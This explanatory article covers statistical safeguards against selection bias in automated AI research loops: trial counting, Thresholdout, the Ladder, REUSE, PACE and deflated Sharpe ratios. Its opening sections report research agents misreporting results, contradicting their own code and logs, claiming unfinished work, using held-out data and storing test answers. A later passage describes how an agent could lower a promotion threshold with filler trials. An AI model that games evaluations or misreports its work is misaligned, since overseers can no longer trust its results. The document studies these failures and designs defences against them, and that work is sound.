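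InnovationEval covers one discovery and a handful of models, so it cannot establish how common such behaviour is, but it shows that a written account can mislead without containing a false number. Every reported score came from a real run, and Epoch needed the transcripts to see why the scores were misleading.

The episode is also evidence against a sharp separation between luck and dishonesty. Rerunning one method and keeping the best score selects for luck, just as in the example of the hundred equal classifiers. A correction for the number of trials would have removed much of the inflation in the score, but the agents didn't report that number.

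### Misreporting is more common than leakage

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a larger benchmark, gives some idea of how often different faults occur. It gave nine agents 15 open problems, most proposed by scientists with ties to US national laboratories. Each agent had to run experiments and write a paper on every problem. An AI judge compared the 135 papers with the agents' code and logs and found that 114 failed at least one integrity requirement.

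| Fault (a paper can have several) | Papers out of 135 |
|---|---|
| The paper does not match its code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent never completed | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| The paper misreports the results of the baseline | 15 |
| The paper presents hard-coded results as computed | 2 |

These counts suggest that reporting is more to blame than access. Held-out data influenced development in about one paper in six, whereas about five in eight contained numbers that contradicted the records. But about half the problems were exploratory, with no single score to maximise, so agents had less reason to exploit test data than they would in an autoresearch loop. The counts also don't show how much each fault inflated a result, and training on the test answers can distort a score more than a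 dozen small discrepancies between a paper and its code.

GPT-6 Astra passed every integrity requirement on 11 of its 15 papers, while six of the nine agents did not do so on any paper. The number of failures also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different model grade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and rules, it passed twice as many as the original judge.

They also checked 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run. In one paper, an agent reported 0.1000 as the result for one of its models. That number appears 24 times in the agent's files, and the closest match was a configuration setting.

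These errors are not all selective reporting, because a number from the wrong run does not necessarily make a paper look better. But they limit what publishing the files can achieve. An automatic check that only looked for each reported number somewhere in the files would accept 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers. An auditor has to know which run produced each number, and a later section examines whether research agents keep records that show this.

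### Explanations written after the results

A theory in a report can also hide how much the researcher searched before finding the result. Readers usually trust a result more if the researcher predicted it for a stated reason, because this suggests that she did not simply try everything. Researchers can now use language models to produce such reasons after seeing the result, with almost no effort.

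In *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025) demonstrated this on a large scale. They combined items from company accounts into more than 30,000 signals that might predict share returns, then put them through a standard series of tests, including a comparison of each signal with over 200 known ones. Language models then wrote complete academic papers about the signals that passed, so the results existed before any of the theories that explain them. According to Penn State, Velikov's university, the project began as data mining, and the idea of generating papers came later.

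The numbers of signals and papers differ between versions. The 2025 working paper, *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, has 96 signals and three papers for each, or 288 papers. The version published in 2026, *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, has 95 signals. Novy-Marx and Velikov's project website lists four papers for each of the 95, or 380 papers. One paper explains the signal by the slow spread of information among investors, another by companies' production decisions, and a third by consumption. The language model chooses the explanation in the fourth.

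If the same signal fits three different theories equally well, none of them makes the signal more likely to be real. But a reader who saw only one of the papers might accept weaker statistical evidence because of its theory. Harvey, Liu and Zhu's hurdle of a t-ratio above 3 would be too low for such a search. If 30,000 worthless signals were independent, about 80 would have a t-ratio beyond 3 in either direction, and the highest would be about 4.1.

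The surviving signals may still have value despite that calculation. Many of the 30,000 are closely related, which lowers the number expected to pass by luck, and the tests require more than one high t-ratio. Novy-Marx and Velikov also state the size of their search, so anyone can correct for it. The danger is a paper that presents one of these signals with the same theory but doesn't mention the other 29,999. Velikov calls the project an "early warning signal" of what AI can do to research.

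No restriction on test data would have prevented this problem, because the search used historical data in the usual way and the language models could write a convincing explanation without seeing anything improper. The missing fact was the number of trials, as Bailey and colleagues argue.

### Leakage and luck can produce the same number

Defenders of trial counts also reply that the same gain in score can have different causes. Suppose a paper reports that a new program scores 82% on 2,000 test cases, compared with a known 80% for the old one. The gain could be a real improvement, or it could be luck, since the best of 45 independent programs with 80% accuracy would score about 82% on average. The agent could also have tried a single program and stored the answers to 200 of the cases in it, as Codex stored verse numbers in the Quran experiment. The program would have been right on 160 of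 those anyway, so the other 40 add two points.

An outside reader sees the same sentence in all three cases. She can recognise luck only if she knows how many programs the agent tried and how similar they were. She also needs the code and a record of which data the agent opened to recognise stored answers. So nobody can rule out the number of trials as the fault before seeing the records needed to identify the actual one.

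The claim that honest search adds little error is weaker for small evaluation sets than for large ones. It is also weakened by the results of Sun and colleagues' loops, where about a fifth of the promotions brought no detectable benefit even though the agents neither read the answers nor hid any results.

A single test on sealed data would show how much of the 82% was false, whether the error came from luck or stored answers. It would not show which of the two was the cause, and a laboratory needs to know that before its next search. More evaluation cases would reduce the effect of luck, but an agent that can read the answers could store the new ones too.

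## The case for limiting what the evaluation reveals

An agent that can read the evaluation answers can store them in its program, and one that sees only scores can still work out some of them, as the majority-vote attack does. In both cases, the program can fit the evaluation set only through information that comes back from it. This suggests letting the agent run any number of experiments but telling it less about each result, which would not require counting trials.

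The description-length argument from the case for machine learning shows how much shorter replies could help. Suppose an agent scores 100 programs on 10,000 yes/no cases. An exact score has 10,001 possible values, so there are 10,001¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of replies, and at most that many possible final programs. Shorter replies reduce the number of possible final programs, which puts a tighter limit on the error.

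| Reply after each of 100 trials | Information in all the replies | Largest error of the final program's score (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 1,329 bits | 21.5 points |
| Whether the program beat the previous best | 100 bits | 6.0 points |
| The same, with at most seven improvements | 34 bits | 3.7 points |

The last row resembles the one-bit feedback that Bertran and colleagues gave their explorers, which did as well with it as with full scores.

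### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, turned this idea into an algorithm called Thresholdout. An analyst may use a training set freely but can query a second dataset, the holdout set, only through the algorithm. When she asks for the accuracy of a classifier, it does the following:

1. It calculates the accuracy on the training set and on the holdout set.
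2. If the two differ by less than a threshold T, give or take some random noise, it returns the training accuracy.
3. Otherwise it returns the holdout accuracy with noise added and deducts one from a budget B.
4. Once the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

In step 2, the analyst learns only that the two accuracies roughly agree, which is one bit of information. In step 3 she learns more, but the noise hides the influence of any one case. The technique comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any member's data. If no reply depends much on any single case, the analyst can't use the replies to tailor a classifier to particular cases.

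Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on pure noise, using 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label. Their simulated analyst kept the variables that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. With ordinary access to the holdout set, the classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the overfitting essentially disappeared. When 20 of the variables were related to the labels, the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier.

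In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. But the constants in the proof are so large that guaranteeing answers within 4 points over 200 questions takes about nine million holdout cases, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend these constants for direct use, and their experiment used much weaker settings. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) derives an error bound that users can calculate for their own settings, but at 95% confidence the bound is at least 4.5 times T.

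Thresholdout is also a poor fit for research agents. With a threshold T of 4 points, as in the experiment, it would hide most of the small gains an autoresearch loop makes. A large neural network may label nearly all its training data correctly, so its training accuracy would keep differing from its holdout accuracy and quickly use up the budget. Dwork and colleagues note that the first estimate doesn't have to come from the training set, so it could come from a separate development set.

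### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards, where contestants mainly need to know the best score so far. If a new entry beats the best published score by more than a fixed step, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it repeats the old score, and it adds no noise in either case. With a step of one point and a published best of 80%, successive entries scoring 80.6%, 79.2% and 81.4% would get back 80%, 80% and 81%.

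The proof works by counting the possible sequences of replies. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so with a step of one point there can be at most about 100 improvements, however many entries a contestant submits. The timing of those improvements and the new scores determine every reply, so far fewer sequences are possible than if the leaderboard returned exact scores. Blum and Hardt show that after k entries on n cases, the published best score differs from the true best by at most a constant times (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). The error from the majority-vote attack on an ordinary leaderboard grows much faster with k.

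The Ladder's guarantee is still loose. For 200 entries on 10,000 cases, even the best choice of step gives a bound of about 15 points. In practice it did much better. Blum and Hardt adapted their attack to the Ladder by combining only the random lists that had set a new record, and the resulting error was no larger than chance would produce among that many random lists. Records become rarer as the best score rises, so the attacker soon stops learning anything. They also replayed 1,785 entries from the photo-quality competition through the Ladder, and the rankings barely changed.

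That practical version has no fixed step and instead publishes a new score when the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two entries. A candidate exactly as good as the current best would pass a single such comparison about one time in six. That rate may be acceptable for a leaderboard, but an autoresearch loop that used this rule to promote changes could still accept many worthless ones.

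Running several agents in parallel weakens the protection, because they can pool the different things they learn. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. By that rule, eight cooperating agents with separate Ladders would need eight times as many cases as one.

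### REUSE and the count of possible histories

Thresholdout and the Ladder limit errors in reported scores. REUSE, a method Sun and colleagues proposed in September 2026, limits false promotions instead. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, every promotion in a run is a real improvement, even though the loop uses the same evaluation set throughout.

The guarantee requires two conditions. First, the evaluation set must be independent of everything that shapes the search at the start, including the agent and its development data. A public benchmark that appeared in a language model's training data would violate this condition. Second, during the search, the agent may learn only which candidate, if any, REUSE promoted in each round. It sees no scores or failed cases from the evaluation set, though it can study its development data without limit.

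For each comparison, REUSE uses the paired test from the first section, which adaptive reuse would normally invalidate.

Sun and colleagues solve this by considering every history that could have occurred. Suppose the agent proposes eight candidates per round. Each round has nine possible outcomes, because either one of the eight wins or none does, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 possible histories at the start of round 3. If the agent's random choices and development data are fixed, each history determines the current system and the next eight candidates, and someone could work them out without opening the evaluation set. The 81 × 8 = 648 possible comparisons in round 3 are therefore all valid tests, and they always include the eight that the loop actually makes. If the method controls the error across all 648, it also controls the error for those eight, even though the evaluation data influenced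 which eight took place.

In general, let K be the number of candidates per round and p the number of promotions before round t. Those promotions can fall in C(t−1, p) different sets of rounds, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each promotion could have gone to any of K candidates, which gives C(t−1, p) × K^p histories. Each history leads to K new comparisons. REUSE therefore gives each comparison the error budget

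δ = α × w × v / ( C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1) )

The weights w = 1/[t(t+1)] and v = 1/[(p+1)(p+2)] divide the total error budget α among the rounds and among the possible numbers of promotions. Because 1/[t(t+1)] equals 1/t − 1/(t+1), the values of w add up to exactly 1 over an endless run, and the same is true of v. For a given t and p, the number of comparisons multiplied by δ is α × w × v, which adds up to at most α over all t and p. The probability of any error is at most the sum of the separate error probabilities, so for the whole run it is at most α.

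REUSE uses half of each δ for the paired test and the other half for a lower bound on the size of the gain. Adding up these bounds over a run gives a guaranteed minimum for the total improvement.

### Round 10 after two promotions

Take α = 0.05, eight candidates per round, and a run that has made two promotions before round 10. The calculation is as follows:

1. The weights are w = 1/(10 × 11) = 1/110 and v = 1/(3 × 4) = 1/12.
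2. The two promotions can fall in C(9, 2) = 36 different pairs of rounds.
3. K^(p+1) is 8³ = 512.
4. The budget is δ = 0.05 / (110 × 12 × 36 × 512), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

Sun and colleagues show that the smallest gain the test can detect is approximately √(2d × ln(2/δ) / n), where d is the share of cases on which the two systems disagree. Here ln(2/δ) is 20.7. If the systems disagree on 5% of cases, the smallest detectable gain is about 1.4 points with 10,000 cases and 3.2 points with 2,000. The chance of passing rises gradually with the true gain, and the formula gives a point in the middle of that rise. By my normal approximation to the test, a candidate with a true gain of 1.4 points on 10,000 cases would pass about two times in three.

 

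The table shows what the strictness costs when two systems disagree on exactly 500 of 10,000 cases.

| Rule | Wins the candidate needs out of 500 | Observed gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| One test at the 5% level | 269 | 0.4 points |
| Bonferroni for 1,600 comparisons | 296 | 0.9 points |
| REUSE in round 10 after two promotions | 318 | 1.4 points |

Promotions raise the smallest detectable gain much more than rejections do. With 10,000 cases and no promotions, that gain would be 1.3 points in round 200. After 13 promotions, about as many as the careless loop made per run, it would be 3.1 points. Under REUSE, it is therefore better for a search to submit several small edits together than one at a time.

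Some increase of this kind is unavoidable. Sun and colleagues construct an agent that attaches a meaningless variation to each of its real improvements. The promotion decisions gradually reveal which variations happen to score well on the evaluation set, and the agent combines those into a final candidate with no real gain. They prove that, for a broad class of promotion rules, this agent will almost certainly obtain a false promotion if the hurdle rises too slowly. The proof uses graded scores, so it does not directly cover tests that mark answers only as right or wrong.

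### What strict control achieved in live loops

Sun and colleagues compared REUSE with seven other rules in the forest-cover experiment from the first section, with 30 runs for each size of evaluation set. The table gives the number of false promotions out of all promotions, and the average final improvement on separate cases. "Best-of-K" is the careless loop that promotes the highest scorer. "Elite" promotes in the same way but develops its candidates from any of the four best systems so far.

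| Rule | False promotions, 2,000 cases | Final gain, 2,000 cases | False promotions, 10,000 cases | Final gain, 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | 75 of 390 | 7.04 points | 71 of 426 | 7.19 points |
| Elite | 89 of 429 | 6.72 points | 59 of 410 | 6.85 points |
| Paired test at the 5% level | 4 of 193 | 6.45 points | 3 of 243 | 7.23 points |
| Bonferroni | 0 of 38 | 2.35 points | 0 of 194 | 6.90 points |
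| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 points | 0 of 177 | 7.19 points |

REUSE made no false promotions, compared with 20.7% for Elite on the small set. It also avoided the heavy losses of the Bonferroni rule, even though its hurdle in the worked case is higher, because it queried the evaluation set only about four times per run. It first screened its drafts on a development set of 20,000 examples and submitted only those that clearly passed. If each query tests one screened draft, K is 1, and the fourth query after two promotions has a budget of about 7 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁹.

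The other rules had no such screening step, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the statistical method. When Sun and colleagues made REUSE query the evaluation set in every round, it still avoided false promotions but made only 1.0 promotion per run on 2,000 cases and 3.3 on 10,000. Much of its success therefore comes from first selecting candidates on a large development set.

Best-of-K ended as high as REUSE on both evaluation sets despite its false promotions. Most of these must have been nearly harmless, since the worst lost only 0.89 points and the real gains far outweighed them. Four unusually good runs, which gained between 9.7 and 10.8 points, also raised REUSE's average on the small set. The other 26 gained about 6.5 points on average. This experiment gives no reason to accept strict control to someone who wants only a good final system.

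The case is stronger for someone who wants to know which changes work. A researcher who published every promotion as a finding would be wrong about one in five of the changes that best-of-K promoted. But a plain paired test at the 5% level removed about 95% of the false promotions, and the Bonferroni rule removed all of them without correcting for adaptive reuse. So the experiment supports testing changes before promoting them, but provides little evidence that the additional correction for possible histories was necessary.

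REUSE can also guarantee a minimum gain without any sealed data. On 2,000 cases, a direct comparison of the final system with the starting one guaranteed an average of 3.1 of the 7.0 points gained. A sealed test would guarantee more, but its cases could not have guided the search. If the two systems disagreed on 15% of cases, a 7-point gain on 2,000 sealed cases would guarantee about 5.6 points.

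All these results come from one dataset and one proposer, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 2024 language model with 7 billion parameters. The model could change at most two settings at a time, chosen from a fixed menu. An agent that writes its own code has many more ways to exploit an evaluation set, but may also find larger improvements that easily pass a strict test.

### Testing by betting

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses a paired test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The test works like a series of bets, starting with one unit of money. Each case where the two systems disagree is a bet of half the current total on the candidate. The total grows by half if the candidate is right and shrinks by half if it is wrong. PACE promotes the candidate if the total reaches 20.

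If the candidate is no better than the current system, these bets are at best fair, so the expected running total never exceeds 1. The total is also never negative, which makes it a measure of evidence called an e-value. By Ville's inequality, it then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, no matter when the test stops.

Eight straight wins are enough for a promotion, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6. But the example from the first section, with 15 wins in 20 disagreements, ends at only 1.5¹⁵ × 0.5⁵ = 13.7. It passes an ordinary test at the 5% level but may fall short here, depending on the order of the wins, because a test that allows checking the result after every case requires stronger evidence.

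PACE limits the chance of error for each candidate, but not across the whole run. If 200 candidates are all useless, it may promote up to ten of them on average. Its guarantee also assumes that the evaluation cases did not influence the candidate's design, but ZayxShawn reuses the same cases and treats the effect of doing so as an empirical question.

The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, which revised their own prompts and scored each revision on only 40 questions. When no large improvement was available and the models' answers varied at random, a loop that kept every apparent gain promoted 13 to 21 revisions per run, and 72% to 100% of those promotions were false. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy as a result. PACE promoted fewer than one revision per run and kept performance near its starting level.

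In another test, ZayxShawn gave the models a harmful instruction that a revision could remove. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 74 points under PACE and 54 under the careless rule, and its results varied much more between runs under the careless rule. With only five runs, the difference in averages could be chance. Still, false promotions can evidently damage the final system when the evaluation set is tiny and the system is fragile. They did not damage it in Sun and colleagues' experiment, which used at least 2,000 cases. In ZayxShawn's experiment, an ordinary paired test matched PACE's gain, so the main benefit of betting was fewer evaluations.

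### Error budgets for a whole run

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, SGM, that limits the probability of any false promotion during a run. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. SGM replaces the proof with a statistical test. The k-th test gets an error budget of 0.05/[k(k+1)], which is 0.025 for the first test and about 0.00045 for the tenth.

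SGM requires fresh evidence for every test, drawn after the agent has fixed its candidate. In one demonstration, Wu and colleagues drew 25,000 images at random from a pool of about 50,000 for each test. The first candidate gained 11.7 points on development data and passed with a gain of 11.9 on its test draw. The second gained 0.4 points on development data but showed no gain on its test draw, so SGM rejected it. Repeated draws from one pool count as fresh only for measuring accuracy on that pool, and they cannot show that the improvement extends beyond it.

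In alpha-investing, which the statisticians Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced in 2008, each test uses part of the remaining error budget, and each successful test restores some of it. This controls a version of the false discovery rate, so it allows a few false promotions among many real ones. A long series of failures can still exhaust the budget, a problem known as alpha-death. ZayxShawn tried a related method that limits the false discovery rate over a stream of tests, and the method missed the one real improvement at its strictest setting.

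| Method | Error it limits | Can it reuse the evaluation data? |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholdout | Error in each reported score | Yes, until the budget runs out |
| The Ladder | Error in the best reported score | Yes |
| REUSE | Any false promotion in the run | Yes, if the agent sees only promotion decisions |
| PACE | False promotion of each candidate | Not under its guarantee |
| SGM | Any false promotion in the run | No; it needs new draws for each test |
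| Alpha-investing | Share of false promotions | Generally not, if earlier results shaped the candidates |

E-values have no row because they measure evidence and do not by themselves set a limit for the run. SGM can use them too, with a stricter threshold for each new test.

### Gains that strict rules miss

Wu and colleagues measured the effects of a run-wide guarantee in four simulated settings with 2,000 runs each. With SGM, 0.15% to 0.20% of runs contained a false promotion, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% when every test used the 5% level. But SGM also missed real improvements, its final systems were worse in all four settings, and its tests needed more data. Almost all the false promotions it prevented involved changes with no effect, and harmful promotions were already very rare at the 5% level.

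The loss grows as the run continues. In the simulation, SGM's test had a 28.7% chance of detecting a modest improvement at the 5% level, but only a 4.6% chance at the stricter level used for the tenth test. Wu and colleagues calculate that no test with the same 512 observations could exceed 14.6% at that stricter level. They also prove that if each test can supply only limited evidence, the expected number of promotions over an endless run is finite. A system meant to keep improving therefore needs tests that grow larger over time, or a guarantee that does not cover its whole lifetime.

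How strict the test should be depends on how much harm a false promotion would do. If an engineer can undo a useless change to a training program at any time, a 5% test on each candidate may be enough. A run-wide guarantee makes more sense if each accepted change is expensive to operate, or if other researchers will build on it without testing it again.

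## Can an agent's trials be counted?

Hiding scores from an agent works without a count of its trials, but most corrections from finance need at least a rough one, for example to calculate K(N), the expected best result of N worthless trials. Even a rough count can be hard to get for a research agent. Nikolopoulos (2026) points out in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* that the number of strategies tried in machine learning is often implicit or "effectively infinite".

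### Where trials go missing

| What makes the count uncertain | Can a log capture it? |
|---|---|
| Side experiments within one step | Yes, if a single program does all the scoring and records each score |
| Abandoned runs | Yes, if the log opens an entry before the run starts |
| Restarts with new seeds | Yes, if the log records the seed separately from the other settings |
| Parallel agents | Only if someone combines the logs of all the agents |
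| Knowledge from earlier searches on the same benchmark | Mostly not |

One of the agents that Lee and colleagues tested produced 60 training runs, from 12 configurations with five seeds each. Its log folders also held six entries on choosing hyperparameters and 141 on audits. The 60 runs count as 12 trials, with a K(N) of 1.67, if the agent averaged the five seeds before comparing configurations, but as 60 trials, with a K(N) of 2.35, if it could report the best single run. The correct count therefore depends on how the agent chose its result as well as on the number of runs in the log.

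Side experiments inflate the final score only if they use the evaluation data. An agent can try a hundred learning rates on its training data without adding any selection bias to its evaluation score. A complete count requires a record of every use of the evaluation data. *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gençay, 2026) achieves this for trading strategies by not letting the agent write code. The agent assembles each strategy from approved parts, and a single program runs every backtest and adds it to the ledger. An autoresearch agent needs more freedom, but a laboratory could keep the evaluation data on a separate server and count the agent's requests. This is less reliable for market prices, which an agent may be able to find elsewhere.

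Several research systems already record their failures. *Auto-FL-Research* (2026), which searches for ways to train a model on data held by separate owners, marks every candidate as "keep", "discard" or "crash". *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) keeps records of failed runs because losing the difficult ones could improve a benchmark's results. A run that crashes before producing a score adds no selection bias because it cannot be selected, but a run that the agent stops because early results look poor does count as a trial, since the agent would have continued it if they had looked good. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists two other ways for trials to disappear from the record: leaving pilot studies unreported and excluding runs after seeing their results.

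Restarts are easier to handle. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that groups proposals differing only in their seed and reruns the best few configurations on new seeds. A configuration that won because of a lucky seed then loses its advantage. New seeds do not remove luck that comes from the evaluation cases, so the number of configurations tried still matters.

When agents run in parallel, the trial count from any one agent's log can be too low even if the log is complete. If a laboratory runs eight agents for 100 trials each and publishes the best result, it has run 800 trials and K(N) is 3.19. Counting only the 100 trials in the winning agent's log would give 2.53.

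Knowledge from earlier searches is the hardest to count. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that keeps unusually thorough records, including every language model call and plans saved before the experiments that use them. Its instructions forbid reading files from earlier runs, but no access control enforces this. Even if access were blocked, the language model would still have whatever it learned in training about which methods do well on a public benchmark. A laboratory can avoid the problem by collecting new evaluation cases, because earlier searches cannot have fitted cases that did not yet exist.

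### Similar trials count for less

Because similar trials share much of their luck, some corrections use the effective number of trials, the number of independent trials that would produce the same selection bias. One common estimate is the Kish formula:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between pairs of trials. The formula comes from survey statistics, where neighbours often give similar answers. It gives the number of independent answers that would estimate the average as precisely as the survey does.

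Suppose an agent tests 100 strategies, consisting of ten identical copies of each of ten uncorrelated strategies. Of the 4,950 pairs, 450 have a correlation of 1 and the rest have a correlation of 0, so ρ is 0.091. The formula gives 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.091) = 10, the correct number of distinct strategies.

Now suppose that all 100 strategies are different, but every pair has a correlation of 0.091. The formula still gives 10, which is far too low. *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (Pav, 2026) notes that evenly correlated scores can be converted into independent ones without changing which strategy wins. By the √(1 − ρ) rule from the first section, the expected best score falls only from 2.53 to 2.41 standard deviations, about the same as for 72 independent trials. A correction based on 10 trials would put the expected best at 1.57 and accept too many lucky strategies.

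Another approach uses the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which indicate how much variation each separate pattern explains. Nikolopoulos divides N² by the sum of all the squared correlations, including each trial's correlation of 1 with itself. This gives 10 for the identical copies and 55 for the evenly correlated strategies. The second figure is closer than the Kish formula's, but Nikolopoulos does not claim that the method works for every pattern of correlation.

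A 2018 method summarised by CXO Advisory groups the known backtests into clusters with similar returns and counts the clusters. It can also avoid counting inherited trials by assuming that researchers have already tried nearly everything. That assumption is more plausible for a mature field than for a new benchmark.

### A search that raises its own threshold

Gençay's first study applied the deflated Sharpe ratio after the search had ended. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies for trading US shares, and the best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on data from 2017 to 2021. The ledger recorded 102 trials, and the best of that many would be expected to reach 1.21 by luck alone. The strategy's deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86, below the customary threshold of 0.95, and its ordinary Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18 in 2022–2025.

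Gençay also showed that a perfect count of trials does not protect against leaked data. A strategy that used the next day's returns had a Sharpe ratio of about 35 and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 1.00.

In November 2026, Gençay moved the correction inside the search. The new system works as follows:

1. A language model proposes a strategy.
2. A program backtests it and adds its Sharpe ratio to the trial ledger.
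3. The program calculates a threshold, √V × K(N), where N is the number of trials so far and V is the variance of their Sharpe ratios.
4. The strategy becomes the new leader only if it beats both the previous leader and the threshold.
5. At the end, the program compares the leader with the final threshold. If the leader fails, the search reports "no certifiable discovery".

Gençay fixed the plan before running 53 searches, most of them with about 100 trials. The searches used GPT-4.1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Most traded from a set of 453 US shares, with 2022–2025 held out, and a few traded 39 exchange-traded funds, with 2017–2025 held out. An auditing program could recalculate every decision exactly from the recorded scores.

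Of the 37 searches with the threshold, 36 ended in "no certifiable discovery", while all 16 searches without it reported a strategy. On the held-out data, the strategies found for US shares without the threshold had a median Sharpe ratio of −0.22 for GPT-4.1 and 0.38 for Claude Sonnet 5. The one certified strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.58 (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 1.54). The confidence interval included zero for every strategy in the study.

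The contrast between 36 of 37 and 16 of 16 is partly due to design, because a search without a threshold always has a highest scorer to report. The 37 also include 21 searches that varied the stopping rule, the threshold or what the model could see. Of the other 16, which are direct counterparts of the searches without a threshold, 15 certified nothing.

### How mediocre trials lower the threshold

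Once the threshold depends on the ledger, an agent can lower it by adding mediocre strategies. Gençay calls this variance dilution.

Suppose an agent has made 30 trials whose Sharpe ratios have a variance of 0.2. K(30) is 2.07, so the threshold is √0.2 × 2.07 = 0.93, and a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.8 fails. The agent then adds 30 slight variations of an average strategy, all with Sharpe ratios equal to the mean. K(60) is higher, at 2.35, but the variance falls to 0.098, so the threshold drops to 0.74. The same strategy now passes, although its score is no less likely to be luck.

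Adding a trial with an average score lowers the threshold because it reduces the spread, √V, proportionally more than it raises K(N). With N trials in the ledger, √V falls by a fraction of about 1/(2N), while K(N) rises by a fraction of about 1/(2N ln N). At N = 30, the fall is 3.4 times as large as the rise.

Gençay proposes two defences. The first is a variance floor, a minimum value for V that the researcher sets in advance. Gençay used 0.12, based on eight earlier searches. In the example, it would keep the threshold at 0.81, just high enough to reject the strategy. The second is a threshold that never falls, which would stay at 0.93. This removes the benefit of padding but makes the search more cautious, because widely scattered early results raise the threshold permanently. An agent that already has a leading strategy also has a mild incentive to submit harmless filler instead of new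 ideas that might raise the threshold.

Gençay tested the defences on 12 recorded searches by inserting 30 near-average duplicates after the 30th trial. The unprotected threshold fell by a median of 0.18, the one with the variance floor fell by 0.05, and the one designed never to fall did not change.

There is little evidence that the language models exploited this weakness themselves. When GPT-4.1 could see an unprotected threshold, 69% of its strategies were near-duplicates of earlier ones, compared with 65% when it saw only the ordinary results and 64% with a threshold that could not fall. Each figure is the median of three searches, and the difference disappeared when Gençay used a looser definition of a duplicate.

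A correction for the effective number of trials would be even easier to manipulate. Near-copies would raise the average correlation and lower the Kish estimate of that number, so K(N) would fall along with the variance. Gençay therefore uses the full number of trials during the search and calculates the effective number only afterwards.

### Stopping after eight trials

Gençay also tested a rule that ends the search once the threshold has been at or above the leader's score for three trials in a row. Three searches with GPT-4.1 stopped after 8 or 9 trials, about a twelfth of the usual number, and again ended in "no certifiable discovery". Each search cost about $0.10 instead of $1.80.

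A different rule gave each search 100 units of credit, subtracted one for each trial and added 20 for each strategy that passed. It saved no trials, because all three searches ran to the full limit. In each search, one strategy passed but later failed the final check.

Stopping early does little harm when there is nothing to find, but it could end a search before it reaches a good strategy. When Gençay replayed the recorded searches with the three-trial rule, the rule never allowed more than 16 new candidates, so it would have missed any good strategy that appeared later.

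### Six to eight trials, or 10 to 32?

Gençay's abstract gives 6 to 8 effectively independent return streams per hundred trials, based on the eigenvalues. The effective numbers in the main results table are higher because they are Kish estimates, a different measure. They are mostly between 10 and 25, and range from 10 to 32 for the searches with about 100 trials.

Opposite bets are a likely reason for the gap. Suppose 60 of 100 strategies are copies of one that buys rising shares and sells falling ones, and the other 40 do the reverse. The positive and negative correlations nearly cancel, so the average correlation is 0.03 and the Kish formula gives 25 trials. The eigenvalue measure gives 1, because a single pattern explains every result. The correct count for selection bias is about 3, because choosing the better of two opposite bets inflates the result nearly as much as choosing the best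 of three independent ones.

Gençay counts the trials a third way, by the combination of features each strategy used, and finds 22 to 44 distinct ideas in a typical full-length search. All three measures show that the full count overstates how many different strategies the agent tried, so the threshold is too high if the trials' spread comes from luck. Gençay estimates the excess at 0.19 to 0.36 in annual Sharpe ratio.

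### What the 36 refusals can show

A refusal is correct only if the rejected strategy was worthless, and the held-out data covers too short a period to establish that. Over four years, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 0.5, so a strategy's measured ratio must be about 1 before its confidence interval excludes zero. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would reach that level only about 17% of the time. Gençay calculates that confirming a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 takes about 11 years. The intervals can therefore rule out only the possibility that a rejected strategy was very good.

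Some of the rejected strategies did well. In three searches that could also use company accounts, no candidate passed the threshold, while the matching ungated searches chose strategies with held-out Sharpe ratios of up to 0.77. The certified strategy's ratio was 0.58, but the difference is well within the noise.

The study included no strategy known to work, so it cannot measure how often the threshold rejects a good one. A rough calculation suggests that it would do so often. With the variance at its floor of 0.12, the threshold after 100 trials is 0.88. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6, tested on five years of data, would exceed that threshold about one time in four. A higher variance would lower that chance.

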